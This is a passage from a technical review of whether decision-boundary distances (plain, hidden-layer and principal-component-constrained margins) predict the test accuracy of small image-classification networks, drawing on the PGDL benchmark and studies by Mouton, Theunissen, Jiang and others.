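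The distance comes closest to ranking networks reliably when they differ in width. The coefficient for width is clearly positive in five of the six tasks that vary it and near zero in the sixth. Even on Oxford Flowers, where the overall correlation is negative, it is 0.75. This agrees with the width experiment by Theunissen and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the organisers changed width in every layer in some tasks and mainly in the last layer in others.

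In the CIFAR-10 row, five of the six coefficients lie between 0.21 and 0.33, but the overall correlation is 0.02. This may be partly because settings can affect distance and accuracy by very different amounts. Suppose a network has a mean distance of 1.0 and an accuracy of 80%. Making it wider raises these to 1.5 and 81%, while adding weight decay instead raises them to 1.1 and 85%. Distance correctly ranks both changed networks above the original, but wrongly ranks the wider network above the one with weight decay. The granulated coefficient never compares those two networks, because they differ in two settings.

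For the same reason, a distance that predicts accuracy well when one setting varies may still rank networks poorly when several vary. To rank them well, it would have to change with each setting roughly in proportion to that setting's effect on accuracy.

### Were the distances too inaccurate?

Errors in the first-order estimate could obscure a real relationship between distance and test accuracy, because random errors in a predictor generally weaken its correlation with other variables.

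Mouton tested this by measuring distances in three ways for 5,000 training images per network, or for all the training images in Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, which have fewer. The mean correlation was 0.239 when he used the first-order estimate and 0.256 when he used his version of DeepFool with full steps. It fell to 0.188 with steps a quarter as long, which find closer boundary points.

If measurement error were hiding a relationship, the correlation should rise as the distances become more accurate. Replacing the estimate with full-step DeepFool raised the correlation in six of the eight tasks, but mostly by a trivial amount. The largest gain was from 0.36 to 0.45, on CINIC-10 without batch normalisation. Shortening DeepFool's steps then lowered the correlation in all eight tasks, including from 0.03 to −0.16 on CIFAR-10.

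CMI did rise as the distances became more accurate, from 4.1 to 5.0 and then 5.7. However, the largest improvement that Mouton lists from the shorter steps was on CIFAR-10, where CMI rose from 0.1 to 1.8 but the correlation had just turned negative. The more accurate distances were probably more informative on that task only because they ranked the networks in reverse.

Inaccurate measurement can still lower the correlation. In an earlier version of the experiment, Mouton and Theunissen used the same short steps and got a mean correlation of only 0.094. Nearly all of the difference from Mouton's later result comes from the two CINIC-10 tasks, where the earlier correlations were 0.22 and −0.04 and the later ones were 0.64 and 0.44. The likely cause is that the earlier search stopped once a step changed the distance by less than 0.01, while the later search used a threshold of 0.001. The larger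 threshold is too coarse for the CINIC-10 tasks because their distances are about ten times smaller than those in the other tasks.

So a careless search can hide a real relationship, but even a careful one found none on CIFAR-10, Oxford Flowers or Fashion-MNIST. Other details of the measurement made almost no difference. Limiting the search to valid pixel values changed the mean correlation by less than 0.001 in Mouton and Theunissen's experiment. Using the whole training set instead of 5,000 images changed the first-order result from 0.239 to 0.244.

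Measurement error is unlikely to explain the failures, because the relationship became weaker when Mouton reduced the errors he could. Still, none of these distances is exact, and a perfect search might give a different ranking.

### Does the average hide too much?

Another possible cause is the use of the mean distance. Mouton also tried the 2018 method of Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, which fits a linear formula to five statistics of each network's distances. He fitted the formula on two thirds of the networks in a task, used it to make predictions for the remaining third, and averaged the results over 15 such splits.

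With distances measured only in the input space, $R^2$ was 0.86 on SVHN, 0.60 on CIFAR-10, 0.78 on CINIC-10 with batch normalisation, and 0.35 on CINIC-10 without it. On the four contest tasks, $R^2$ was between −0.27 and 0.06, so the formula predicted about as well as a constant guess, or worse.

The mean distance was useless on CIFAR-10. When Mouton kept only the upper quartile and the upper-tail marker, $R^2$ dropped from 0.60 to 0.13, so much of the useful information seems to come from the middle and lower part of the distribution. This fits the theoretical argument that the samples nearest the boundary matter most.

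However, the formula has an advantage over the mean because it is fitted to networks whose accuracy is already known. It can therefore pick up patterns that merely reveal a training setting, such as a distribution shape typical of large batches. Unlike CMI, $R^2$ does not screen out such patterns. With so few networks per task, the formula can also fit chance patterns. On augmented CIFAR-10, its five coefficients and constant were fitted to 21 networks.

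### How far do the results apply?

All 550 networks are small by current standards, with at most 12 convolutional layers. None has skip connections, the shortcuts past layers that most modern image networks use. The images are at most 32 pixels wide, and the organisers shrank the flower and pet photographs to that size. Mouton left out larger networks because they would have needed too much computation.

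On some tasks, above all Fashion-MNIST and Oxford Pets, the networks also differ little in test accuracy. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 92% has a typical sampling error of about 0.3 points, so the true order of many Fashion-MNIST networks is uncertain, and even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would disagree with the measured order on some pairs.

But narrow ranges cannot explain the worst results. The CIFAR-10 networks span almost 20 points and the Oxford Flowers networks more than 15, and distance fails on both. On Fashion-MNIST, constrained margins reach a correlation of 0.60, so its networks can be ranked to some extent.

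No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked larger networks or transformers, the design behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, by plain boundary distance. Recent benchmarks test related measures instead. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, including a 32-layer network with skip connections. They measure the output margin and the size of the input gradient separately; these are roughly the numerator and denominator of the first-order estimate. They warn that their results do not extend to transformers or larger datasets. Zhang and Louis include the larger ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in their tests of fragile measures, one of which is an inverse margin.

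The closest recent work on distance is *Neural Expansion* (2026), which measures how far an image can move in a chosen direction, such as towards another training image of the same class, before its predicted label changes. Over ten epochs of training one fully connected MNIST network, the mean distance had a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy. But any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that the distances could rank separate networks.

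The same paper also deliberately changed the distances. An MNIST network reached 87.4% accuracy with ordinary training, 89.0% with an added objective that lengthened the distances, and 75.2% with one that shortened them. The shortening objective trained the network to confidently mislabel slightly altered training images, which could lower accuracy regardless of its effect on the distances. *Neural Expansion* includes image transformers in other experiments, but it does not use their distances to rank them by accuracy.

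*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) predicts the accuracy of small transformers from their weights. It uses 15,689 transformers trained on MNIST and 15,949 trained to classify news articles, which differ in dropout rate, learning rate, starting weights and the share of the data used for training. The MNIST transformers would suit a test of boundary distance, because their inputs are images and the first-order estimate needs only one gradient per class.

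## Do distances measured inside the network predict better?

Distances measured inside the network predict better on average. On PGDL, the mean distance measured at the first hidden layer puts about 75% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 62% for the distance measured from the image itself. But the first-layer distance fails on one of the eight tasks, and later layers do much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

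### Why measure at a hidden layer?

A network can be cut in two at any hidden layer. The layers before the cut turn an image into a list of features, and the layers after it classify those features. In 2018 Jiang and colleagues conjectured that if distance to the boundary matters for a classifier of images, it should also matter for the layers that classify features, and they tested this.

Three of their CIFAR-10 networks show why the choice of layer could matter. All three fitted their training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracies were 55%, 71% and 85%. The hidden margins were larger in the best network than in the worst, while the distances at the input were slightly smaller. (The worst network had trained with 20% wrong labels.)

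The first-order estimate works the same way at a hidden layer as at the input, except that the gradient of the scores is taken with respect to the features instead of the pixels. Below, $x^l$ is the representation of a sample at layer $l$, and $\hat d^{\,l}(x)$ is its estimated hidden margin, measured towards the highest-scoring other class.

### Correcting for scale

Hidden margins need a correction for scale. In the linear example, multiplying a layer by 10 and dividing the next weights by 10 raised the hidden margin from 4 to 40 without changing any prediction. Jiang and colleagues correct for this with the layer's total variation, the sum of the variances of all its features over the training samples:

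$$\tilde d^{\,l}(x) = \frac{\hat d^{\,l}(x)}{\sqrt{\nu_l}}, \qquad \nu_l = \sum_m \operatorname{Var}(x^l_m).$$

Suppose the two features in the example have variances of 9 and 16. The total variation is 25, and the normalised margin is $4/5 = 0.8$. After the rescaling, the variances are 900 and 1,600, and the normalised margin is $40/50 = 0.8$ again.

This works when the whole layer grows by one factor, but in a ReLU network you can also rescale a single unit. If only the second feature grows tenfold, the representation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 40)$ and the next weights become $(3, 0.4)$. The score is still 20, but the hidden margin is now $20/3.03 = 6.6$, the total variation is $9 + 1600 = 1609$, and the normalised margin drops from 0.8 to 0.16. So two networks that make identical predictions can have different normalised margins.

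Normalised hidden margins can also shrink as accuracy rises. Mouton found this in the MNIST experiment where wider networks were more accurate and had larger boundary distances. Without the normalisation, the hidden margins stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width. He suspects the normalisation is the cause but cannot fully explain the effect. Perhaps wider layers contain more features that vary between images but hardly affect the scores. Such features would increase the total variation without moving the boundary farther away.

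### The 2018 study

Jiang and colleagues trained three pools of networks: 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 216 residual networks (which have skip connections) on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. The residual networks had 32 layers. In every pool they varied the width, the weight decay, the use of batch normalisation, and whether the training images were randomly shifted and mirrored. They also varied dropout in the first pool and the learning rate in the other two. The generalisation gaps ranged from 1 to 35 points in the first pool, from 6 to 13.5 in the second and from 1 to 75 in the third. The researchers released all 756 networks as a dataset called DEMOGEN.

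They measured normalised distances at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, leaving out misclassified training samples. Their linear formula used the logarithms of the 20 statistics, so it in effect multiplied the statistics instead of adding them.

The table gives the adjusted $R^2$, a version of $R^2$ with a small penalty for every number the formula uses.

| Basis of the formula | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
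|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 statistics | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Without normalisation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Best single layer, all five statistics | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Input only, all five statistics | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Jacobian baseline, input only | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

On held-out networks, the full formula reached an $R^2$ of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. Its typical error was probably about 1.5, 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. The study labels these error figures as mean squared errors in thousandths, but that cannot be right, because the gaps for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 would then have to vary more than their range of 6 to 13.5 points allows.

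Jiang and colleagues conclude that measuring at several layers is crucial. Their evidence comes mostly from the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the best single layer reaches only 0.44. In the other two pools, one layer does nearly as well as four. The best layer for residual networks also changed with the data, from the last of the three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 to the first on CIFAR-100.

The Jacobian baseline proposed by Sokolić and colleagues calculates a margin at the input from the slopes of all the scores. It makes input distances seem much worse predictors than they are. When they are summarized with the same statistics and logarithms as the hidden margins, input distances reach 0.77 and 0.82 in two of the pools, but they are nearly useless in the third, where the gaps vary least.

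These results show that the formula can predict the gap, but they are weaker evidence that *larger* distances mean a smaller gap. If the gap simply shrank as distances grew, the coefficients should be negative. In the CIFAR-100 formula, the coefficients at the first hidden layer are −14.3 for the upper quartile but +9.95 for the upper-tail marker. Statistics of the same distribution tend to rise and fall together, so individual coefficients are hard to interpret. Still, the formula clearly uses the shape of the distribution as well as its overall size.

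The formula also has an advantage over a fixed rule because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to networks whose test accuracy they already knew, so each layer and statistic could get whatever weight worked best in that pool. The held-out networks were also similar to those used for the fit. The researchers trained every combination of settings two or three times and do not mention keeping the repeats together when they split the pool. If they split it at random, about nine in ten or more of the held-out networks had the same settings as a network used for the fit. A single formula for all 756 networks also reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.93, but those held-out networks came from the same three pools as the networks used to fit it. The study did not fit a formula to one dataset and apply it to another.

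### The fitted formula on PGDL

Mouton's PGDL test of the fitted formula also covered hidden margins, which he measured at the first, middle and last convolutional layers.

With five statistics per layer, the results were excellent on some tasks and terrible on others. On augmented CIFAR-10, the version that included the input layer had 20 coefficients and a constant, so it could fit the 21 networks used for fitting perfectly even if the distances had no predictive value. Its average $R^2$ on the remaining networks was about −2,215.

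He then kept only the upper quartile and the upper-tail marker at each layer. The next table shows the $R^2$ of this smaller formula, followed by Kendall's $\tau$ for ranking the networks by their mean hidden margin, without the formula.

| Task | $R^2$, input only | $R^2$, hidden layers | $\tau$, first layer | $\tau$, last layer | $\tau$, average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
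| SVHN | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.13 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.07 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
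| Mean | | | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Distances measured in hidden layers predict test accuracy better than distances measured at the input on every task. On six tasks, their $R^2$ lies between 0.63 and 0.93. It is much lower on Oxford Pets and Fashion-MNIST, which Mouton attributes to the small differences in test accuracy between the networks trained on those tasks. These results are slightly optimistic, because he reduced the number of statistics in the formula after seeing a larger version fail on the same tasks.

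### Ranking by a plain average

Without a fit, someone has to choose the layer in advance. The first layer has the highest mean $\tau$, and its mean CMI is 16.7, compared with 4.4 for distances at the input. But it is the best layer on only four of the eight tasks. The last layer ranks the networks much better than the first on CIFAR-10 but is close to useless on both CINIC-10 tasks.

Mouton calls the choice of layer almost arbitrary and says nobody can know beforehand which one will work. That may be a little too pessimistic. Contestants could see the first four tasks in the table while developing their measures, so they could have chosen the layer with the highest mean $\tau$ on those four. That is the first layer, which is also the best of these choices on the four contest tasks. But its advantage there is small, with a mean $\tau$ of 0.36 against 0.33 for the average of all layers.

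The fitted formula did well on CINIC-10 with batch normalisation even though two of its three layers came from later in the network. Mouton suggests that fitting can find a suitable weight for each layer, which a plain average cannot do. This would also explain how using several layers could help in the 2018 study even though averaging over layers does worse on PGDL than using the first layer alone.

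When networks differ in only one training setting, first-layer margins predict test accuracy better than input distances for several settings where input distances do poorly. The mean granulated coefficient rises from −0.03 to 0.60 for learning rate, from −0.12 to 0.46 for batch size, and from 0.21 to 0.53 for weight decay. Only for width does the first layer do worse than the input (0.29 against 0.44). This fits the MNIST result, where normalised margins shrank as networks grew wider and more accurate.

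The coefficients still vary a lot between tasks. For weight decay, first-layer margins order every pair correctly on Oxford Flowers and augmented CIFAR-10, but do no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST. For dropout, the coefficient is 0.96 on SVHN and −0.53 on Oxford Flowers.

Measuring these distances more exactly hardly improves the prediction. Mouton ran his modified DeepFool at the first convolutional layer, where a representation can have about 512,000 numbers, compared with 3,072 in an image. The hidden-layer measurements took about ten days on one graphics processor. The mean $\tau$ rose from 0.51 to 0.53 with full steps and to 0.52 with steps a quarter as long, while CMI fell slightly. The first-order estimate takes far less compute and is good enough for predicting test accuracy.

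### Margins on altered samples

Two networks may keep the training samples equally far from the boundary but behave very differently between those samples. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured hidden margins on altered training samples. One version blends pairs of samples from the same class, and the other flips the images, zooms in or changes their contrast. Natekar and Sharma also replaced the fitted formula with a simple average, because in practice there may be no networks of known accuracy to fit it to.

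| Mean CMI | Four development tasks | Four contest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Blended samples | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Flipped, zoomed or contrast-adjusted samples | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary samples, first layer (Mouton) | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary samples, average of all layers (Mouton) | 16.3* | 3.0 |

\* Calculated, like the other means for ordinary samples, from Mouton's scores for the individual tasks.

Blending seems to help, though the rows come from different experiments. Natekar and Sharma directly compared altered and ordinary samples only on the first two tasks. Blending raised CMI from 40.0 to 47.3 on SVHN but lowered it from 1.9 to 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

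The score of 1.9 should be treated with caution, because Mouton's average over all layers, a very similar measure, scored 29.6 on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The two implementations summarise the distances differently, and Natekar and Sharma say that as little as 1% of the training samples is enough for a reasonable estimate. Whatever its cause, the gap between the two scores is larger than most of the differences between variants of hidden margins.

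Differences in training settings are again a problem when the measure uses altered samples. If only some of the networks were trained on flipped or zoomed images, the measure may partly detect which ones were. Natekar and Sharma preferred blends because blending requires no knowledge of the images and moves each sample towards another that the network was trained on.

### A different normalisation, with a bound

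Total variation treats a layer's features as one cloud of points. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, instead measured how tightly each class clusters, using a quantity called $k$-variance:

1. Draw two random groups of $k$ samples from the same class.
2. Pair each sample in one group with a sample in the other, so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible.
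3. Repeat with new groups and take the mean of this average distance.

Suppose a feature is 0 for half of a class and 10 for the other half, so its standard deviation is 5. With groups of 1,000, nearly every sample is matched with another of the same value, and the average distance is only about 0.18. The $k$-variance is therefore small when a class forms a few tight clusters, even if those clusters are far apart.

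Their theorem gives hidden margins a theoretical basis that the 2018 study lacked. For any threshold $\gamma > 0$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ training samples,

$$\text{test error} \le \big(\text{share of training samples with } \hat d^{\,l} \le \gamma\big) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[L_c V_c\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $V_c$ is the $k$-variance of class $c$, with $k$ equal to the number of training samples in that class, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over the classes. $L_c$ is the largest rate at which the estimated hidden margin can change as the features move. The bound is low when most samples lie far from the boundary and each class forms tight clusters.

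The theorem motivates the measure but does not guarantee the accuracy of the networks Chuang and colleagues tested, for two reasons. First, it assumes the layers before the cut are fixed, but the same training samples shaped those layers. Second, $L_c$ has no useful value for a typical ReLU network, because the estimate can jump where a unit switches, and no finite rate covers a jump. For example, if the lead over another class grows with slope 1 until it reaches 1 and with slope 2 after that, the estimate falls from $1/1 = 1$ to $1/2 = 0.5$ at the switch. Chuang and colleagues set $L_c$ to 1 because the estimate changes at a rate very close to 1 almost everywhere.

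Chuang and colleagues report that their margins beat the alternatives on six of the eight PGDL tasks. That count takes the best of their four versions on each task, two of which use output margins instead of distances. A like-for-like comparison of hidden margins shows almost no gain:

| Mean CMI over eight tasks | First layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Total variation | 17.3 | 15.2 |
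| $k$-variance | 17.4 | 15.5 |

At the first layer, $k$-variance beats total variation on only two tasks, although the gain on one of them, SVHN, is large. Normalisation cannot be the only reason hidden margins predict better than distances at the input, because even without it, first-layer margins score well above the 4.4 that Mouton found at the input. Normalisation adds about six points at the first layer and almost ten at the deep one.

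The normalisation matters more when labels are random. Chuang and colleagues trained one residual network on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another on random ones. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but their generalisation gaps were 12.9 and 89.7 points. Hidden margins without normalisation barely distinguished the two networks, whereas normalising by $k$-variance separated them clearly.

### Other theory and newer tests

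Measuring distance one layer at a time leaves open which layer to use. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid this choice with an "all-layer margin", the smallest combined change, spread over all the layers, that makes the network misclassify a sample. Their bounds on test error avoid the exponential growth with depth that affects some bounds based on output margins. They also designed a training method that enlarges the all-layer margin, and it improved test accuracy on both ordinary and perturbed images. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the margin can rank networks trained in other ways by test accuracy.

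*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the all-layer margin to a method that learns partly from unlabelled data, with a version that measures resistance to transformations of the input. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) studies how many dimensions each layer's representations effectively occupy, rather than distances to the boundary. In a very deep residual network, this number correlated more closely with generalisation towards the later layers. Hidden margins on PGDL do not become steadily better predictors with depth, so the best layer probably depends on what one measures.

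The most direct recent test of hidden margins, *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages* (Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues, 2025), studies a network that detects foreign material pasted into photographs. Such detectors often fail on a different kind of new data, photographs that were later sharpened, denoised or compressed. Three training runs that differed only in their random start averaged 72%, 74% and 66% accuracy on processed images, but all three reached 84% on unprocessed ones, so ordinary test data could not have been used to choose between them.

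The researchers trained the detector 200 times with different settings and kept the 138 versions that were at least 75% accurate on unprocessed images. They measured how much accuracy each version lost under 20 kinds of processing. They added up the five statistics of the normalised hidden margins, or their squares, over all layers, rather than fitting a formula. Versions with larger totals generally lost less accuracy. Looking at each layer separately, they found a clear relationship at the first and last layers and none in between.

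They recommend training several versions and keeping the one with the largest hidden margins. The evidence for this is incomplete, because they also found that versions with higher accuracy on unprocessed images lost more of it under processing. A version with large margins might therefore lose little partly because it had less accuracy to lose. The reported analysis does not compare versions with equal accuracy on unprocessed images, which would settle this.

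## Does it help to search only some directions?

On PGDL, limiting the search for the boundary to the few directions in which the training images vary most helps a great deal. The mean distance then puts about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 62% for plain boundary distance and 75% for distance at the first hidden layer. This method also measures distance at the input, which is the same for every network in a task, so there is no need to choose a layer or correct for its scale.

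### Why the closest boundary point can be uninformative

Suppose each image has two pixels. The first, $x_1$, differs between two classes, and the second, $x_2$, is a border pixel that is zero in every image. Network A gives one class the score $x_1 + 3x_2$, network B gives it the score $x_1$, and both give the other class the score 0. The two networks label every real image identically, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. But at $(1, 0)$ the boundary distance is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ for A and 1 for B, because changing $x_2$ affects A's score but not B's. If the perturbation may change only $x_1$, the distance is 1 for both.

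Mouton and Theunissen give the black border pixels of MNIST as a real example. In a fully connected network, the error gradient is zero for any weight attached to a pixel that is always zero. Unless training also shrinks all weights, the network's response to that pixel is left over from the random initialization.

Few pixels are constant across photographs, but many combinations of pixel values hardly vary. Researchers often picture realistic images as lying on a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. On this view, plain distance predicts accuracy badly because the closest boundary point usually lies off that surface, where no new image will be.

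### Do the shortest perturbations leave the data?

Testing this requires knowing which images are realistic. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset for which this is known, using a program that randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked 1,000 test images, stopping each attack as soon as the label changed. For each successful attack, they looked for the image closest to the perturbed one that the program could have produced from the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbations pointed almost straight out of the set of realistic images.

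They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by its 50 nearest neighbours. But these images have 784 dimensions, so a random direction also keeps about 97% of its length outside any given 50-dimensional subspace. The EMNIST result therefore shows that perturbations do not favour realistic directions, but it does not show that they avoid them.

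Stutz and colleagues also ran attacks that stay on the manifold. These attacks change the program's inputs, such as the rotation or shift, instead of the pixels. For the real datasets, they trained a neural image generator for each class and changed its inputs. Such an attack might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks per size. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. On photographs of faces, they reached the same conclusion from the average length of the ordinary perturbations.

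On-manifold attacks and test error are linked partly by definition, since a realistic image that the network mislabels would count as an error if it were in the test set. The result for ordinary attacks is more informative. More training data made these networks much more accurate without moving the boundary noticeably farther away. Training on the on-manifold examples also lowered test error, mostly when there were few training images. This benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less faithful.

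Mouton used principal component analysis to check the PGDL networks. This method finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For three networks in each of four tasks, he split the minimal perturbations of 10,000 images into components along these directions.

| Components | Share of the variation in the images | Share of the perturbations |
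|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | about 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | largest per component |
| Lowest | 1% | mostly 40% to 80% in total |

The last figure probably exaggerates the role of the lowest components. Mouton added up absolute sizes, so many tiny contributions can make up a large share of the total. If one component has size 1 and a hundred others have size 0.05, the hundred make up 83% of the total but only 20% of the squared length. The top group contains few components, so a random direction would also have a small share there. The best evidence comes from the middle group, whose components individually contribute more than those of either other group.

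*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern for CLIP, a model that links images with text. Perturbing an image shifts more of its representation in CLIP into directions that clean images rarely use.

### Directions that vary little can still matter

The closest boundary points can lie in the directions that distinguish the classes. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured distance to the boundary with a version of DeepFool that searches only within a chosen subspace. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only random noise. The trained network was 100% accurate on test data. The median distance to its boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, 12.4 when the search could use all 99 noise directions,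 and 102 when it could use only three of them.

For real images, they split the input space by spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to patterns that change from pixel to pixel. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer at low frequencies than at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were fairly even across frequencies. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies, so the distances depend on the data and not just on the architecture.

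Another experiment removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had large distances to the decision boundary at the missing frequencies and still reached about 90% test accuracy on ordinary images. A network trained on ordinary images was only 27% accurate on filtered ones. This second network evidently relied on fine patterns, which helped it tell the classes apart.

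A small boundary distance can mean that the network relies on a faint but useful pattern. It does not necessarily mean that a realistic change to the image would alter the predicted label, and accuracy on new images depends on realistic changes.

### Constrained margins

Mouton and Theunissen accordingly restrict the search to the first $m$ principal components of the training images, $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The constrained margin of a sample $x$ with predicted class $i$ is

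$$d_m(x) = \min_{\beta,\; j \neq i} \Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k p_k\Big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i\Big(x + \sum_k \beta_k p_k\Big) = f_j\Big(x + \sum_k \beta_k p_k\Big).$$

Only the perturbation has to be a combination of the chosen components, and the sample keeps all its detail. Like the limits on pixel values, this restriction can increase the distance to the boundary but never decrease it.

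The first-order estimate needs one change. With the components as the rows of a matrix $P$, it becomes

$$\hat d_m(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x))\|_2},$$

so only the slope along the chosen directions counts. In the earlier linear example, class A leads by 20 at $(3, 4)$ and the weights are $(3, 4)$. If the data vary mostly along the first coordinate and $m = 1$, the constrained margin is $20/3 = 6.7$ instead of 4.

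To measure the distance more exactly, they adapted their modified DeepFool, which takes steps a quarter as long as the estimate suggests. Before each step, the adapted version removes the part of every gradient that lies outside the chosen components. It uses what remains to choose the closest class and the step, then converts the step back into pixel values.

Limiting pixel values to their valid range can push the point slightly out of the chosen subspace. The limit matters more here than for plain distance because the perturbations are larger. Without it, the mean rank correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.64 on PGDL and from 0.60 to 0.47 on Fashion-MNIST.

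To choose $m$, Mouton and Theunissen plot how much variation each component explains, in decreasing order and on a logarithmic scale. The Kneedle algorithm then finds the "elbow", where the steep drop flattens out. This gives between three and eight components. The rule doesn't use the class labels or the networks, so $m$ isn't tuned to rank the networks well. Mouton and Theunissen chose the rule after studying the four PGDL tasks that contestants could see, but they used the four contest tasks only for the final test.

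### Results on PGDL

The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between test accuracy and the mean distance of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

| Task | Components | Plain distance, first-order | First hidden layer, first-order | Constrained, first-order | Constrained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| SVHN | 3 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
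| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | 8 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Oxford Pets | 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 5 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The usual headline comparison gives means of 0.66 for constrained margins, 0.24 for plain distance and 0.51 for hidden margins, but it uses a step-by-step search for the first and a first-order estimate for the other two. With the first-order estimate throughout, the mean for constrained margins is 0.58. With the search throughout, Mouton later obtained 0.66, 0.19 and 0.53. Constrained margins have a large advantage over plain distance either way, but only a modest one over hidden margins unless the search is used.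 This effect of the search is clearer in CMI, where constrained margins score 17.6 against 16.8 for hidden margins with the first-order estimate, and 28.1 against 16.7 with the search.

More exact measurement made little difference for plain distances or hidden margins. It likely made a difference here because constrained perturbations are long, and the first-order estimate was least reliable for samples far from the boundary.

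The measure works at least as well on tasks that were not used to design it. Its mean $\tau$ is 0.64 on the four development tasks and 0.68 on the four contest tasks, where plain distance averages 0.06. This is good evidence that the measure is not overfitted to the benchmark.

Constrained margins also correct some of the worst reversals. Among augmented CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in batch size, plain distance put 15 of 16 pairs in the wrong order, while constrained margins ordered all 16 correctly. For learning rate on Oxford Flowers, the granulated coefficient rises from −0.63 with plain distance to 0.96 with constrained margins. Averaged over tasks, the coefficients for learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth and width all lie between 0.52 and 0.68. Constrained margins still fail in some cases, such as weight decay on CINIC-10 with batch normalisation, where the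 coefficient is −0.13.

The calculation takes one or two minutes per network on a single graphics processor. Using fewer images could make it faster, because for most development tasks the ranking hardly changes beyond 500 to 1,000 images.

### Is it the choice of directions that matters?

Any restriction to a few directions might help simply because it forces the search farther away. Mouton tested this on the CIFAR-10 and Oxford Flowers tasks, using 1,000 training images per network. He measured distances within blocks of ten components, from components 1 to 10 down to blocks around the thousandth.

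The first block predicted test accuracy best on both tasks, and much better than ten components chosen at random. Later blocks did progressively worse, ranking the networks in reverse on CIFAR-10 and doing about as well as random components on Oxford Flowers. Beyond the thousandth component, the search often failed to reach the boundary with valid pixel values, so those results mean little.

He also enlarged the subspace step by step instead of moving it. As he added components, the correlation fell to that of plain distance. The diagnosis predicts this, because each added direction makes the search more likely to find a close but uninformative boundary point.

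The two kinds of boundary point also look different. Mouton compared them for ten random images from each of two datasets, using the most accurate network in each task. The unconstrained points were indistinguishable from the original images. The constrained points had visible changes. Parts of CIFAR-10 photographs went dark or changed colour, a faint ankle boot appeared over a pair of trousers, and faint sleeves appeared on other clothes.

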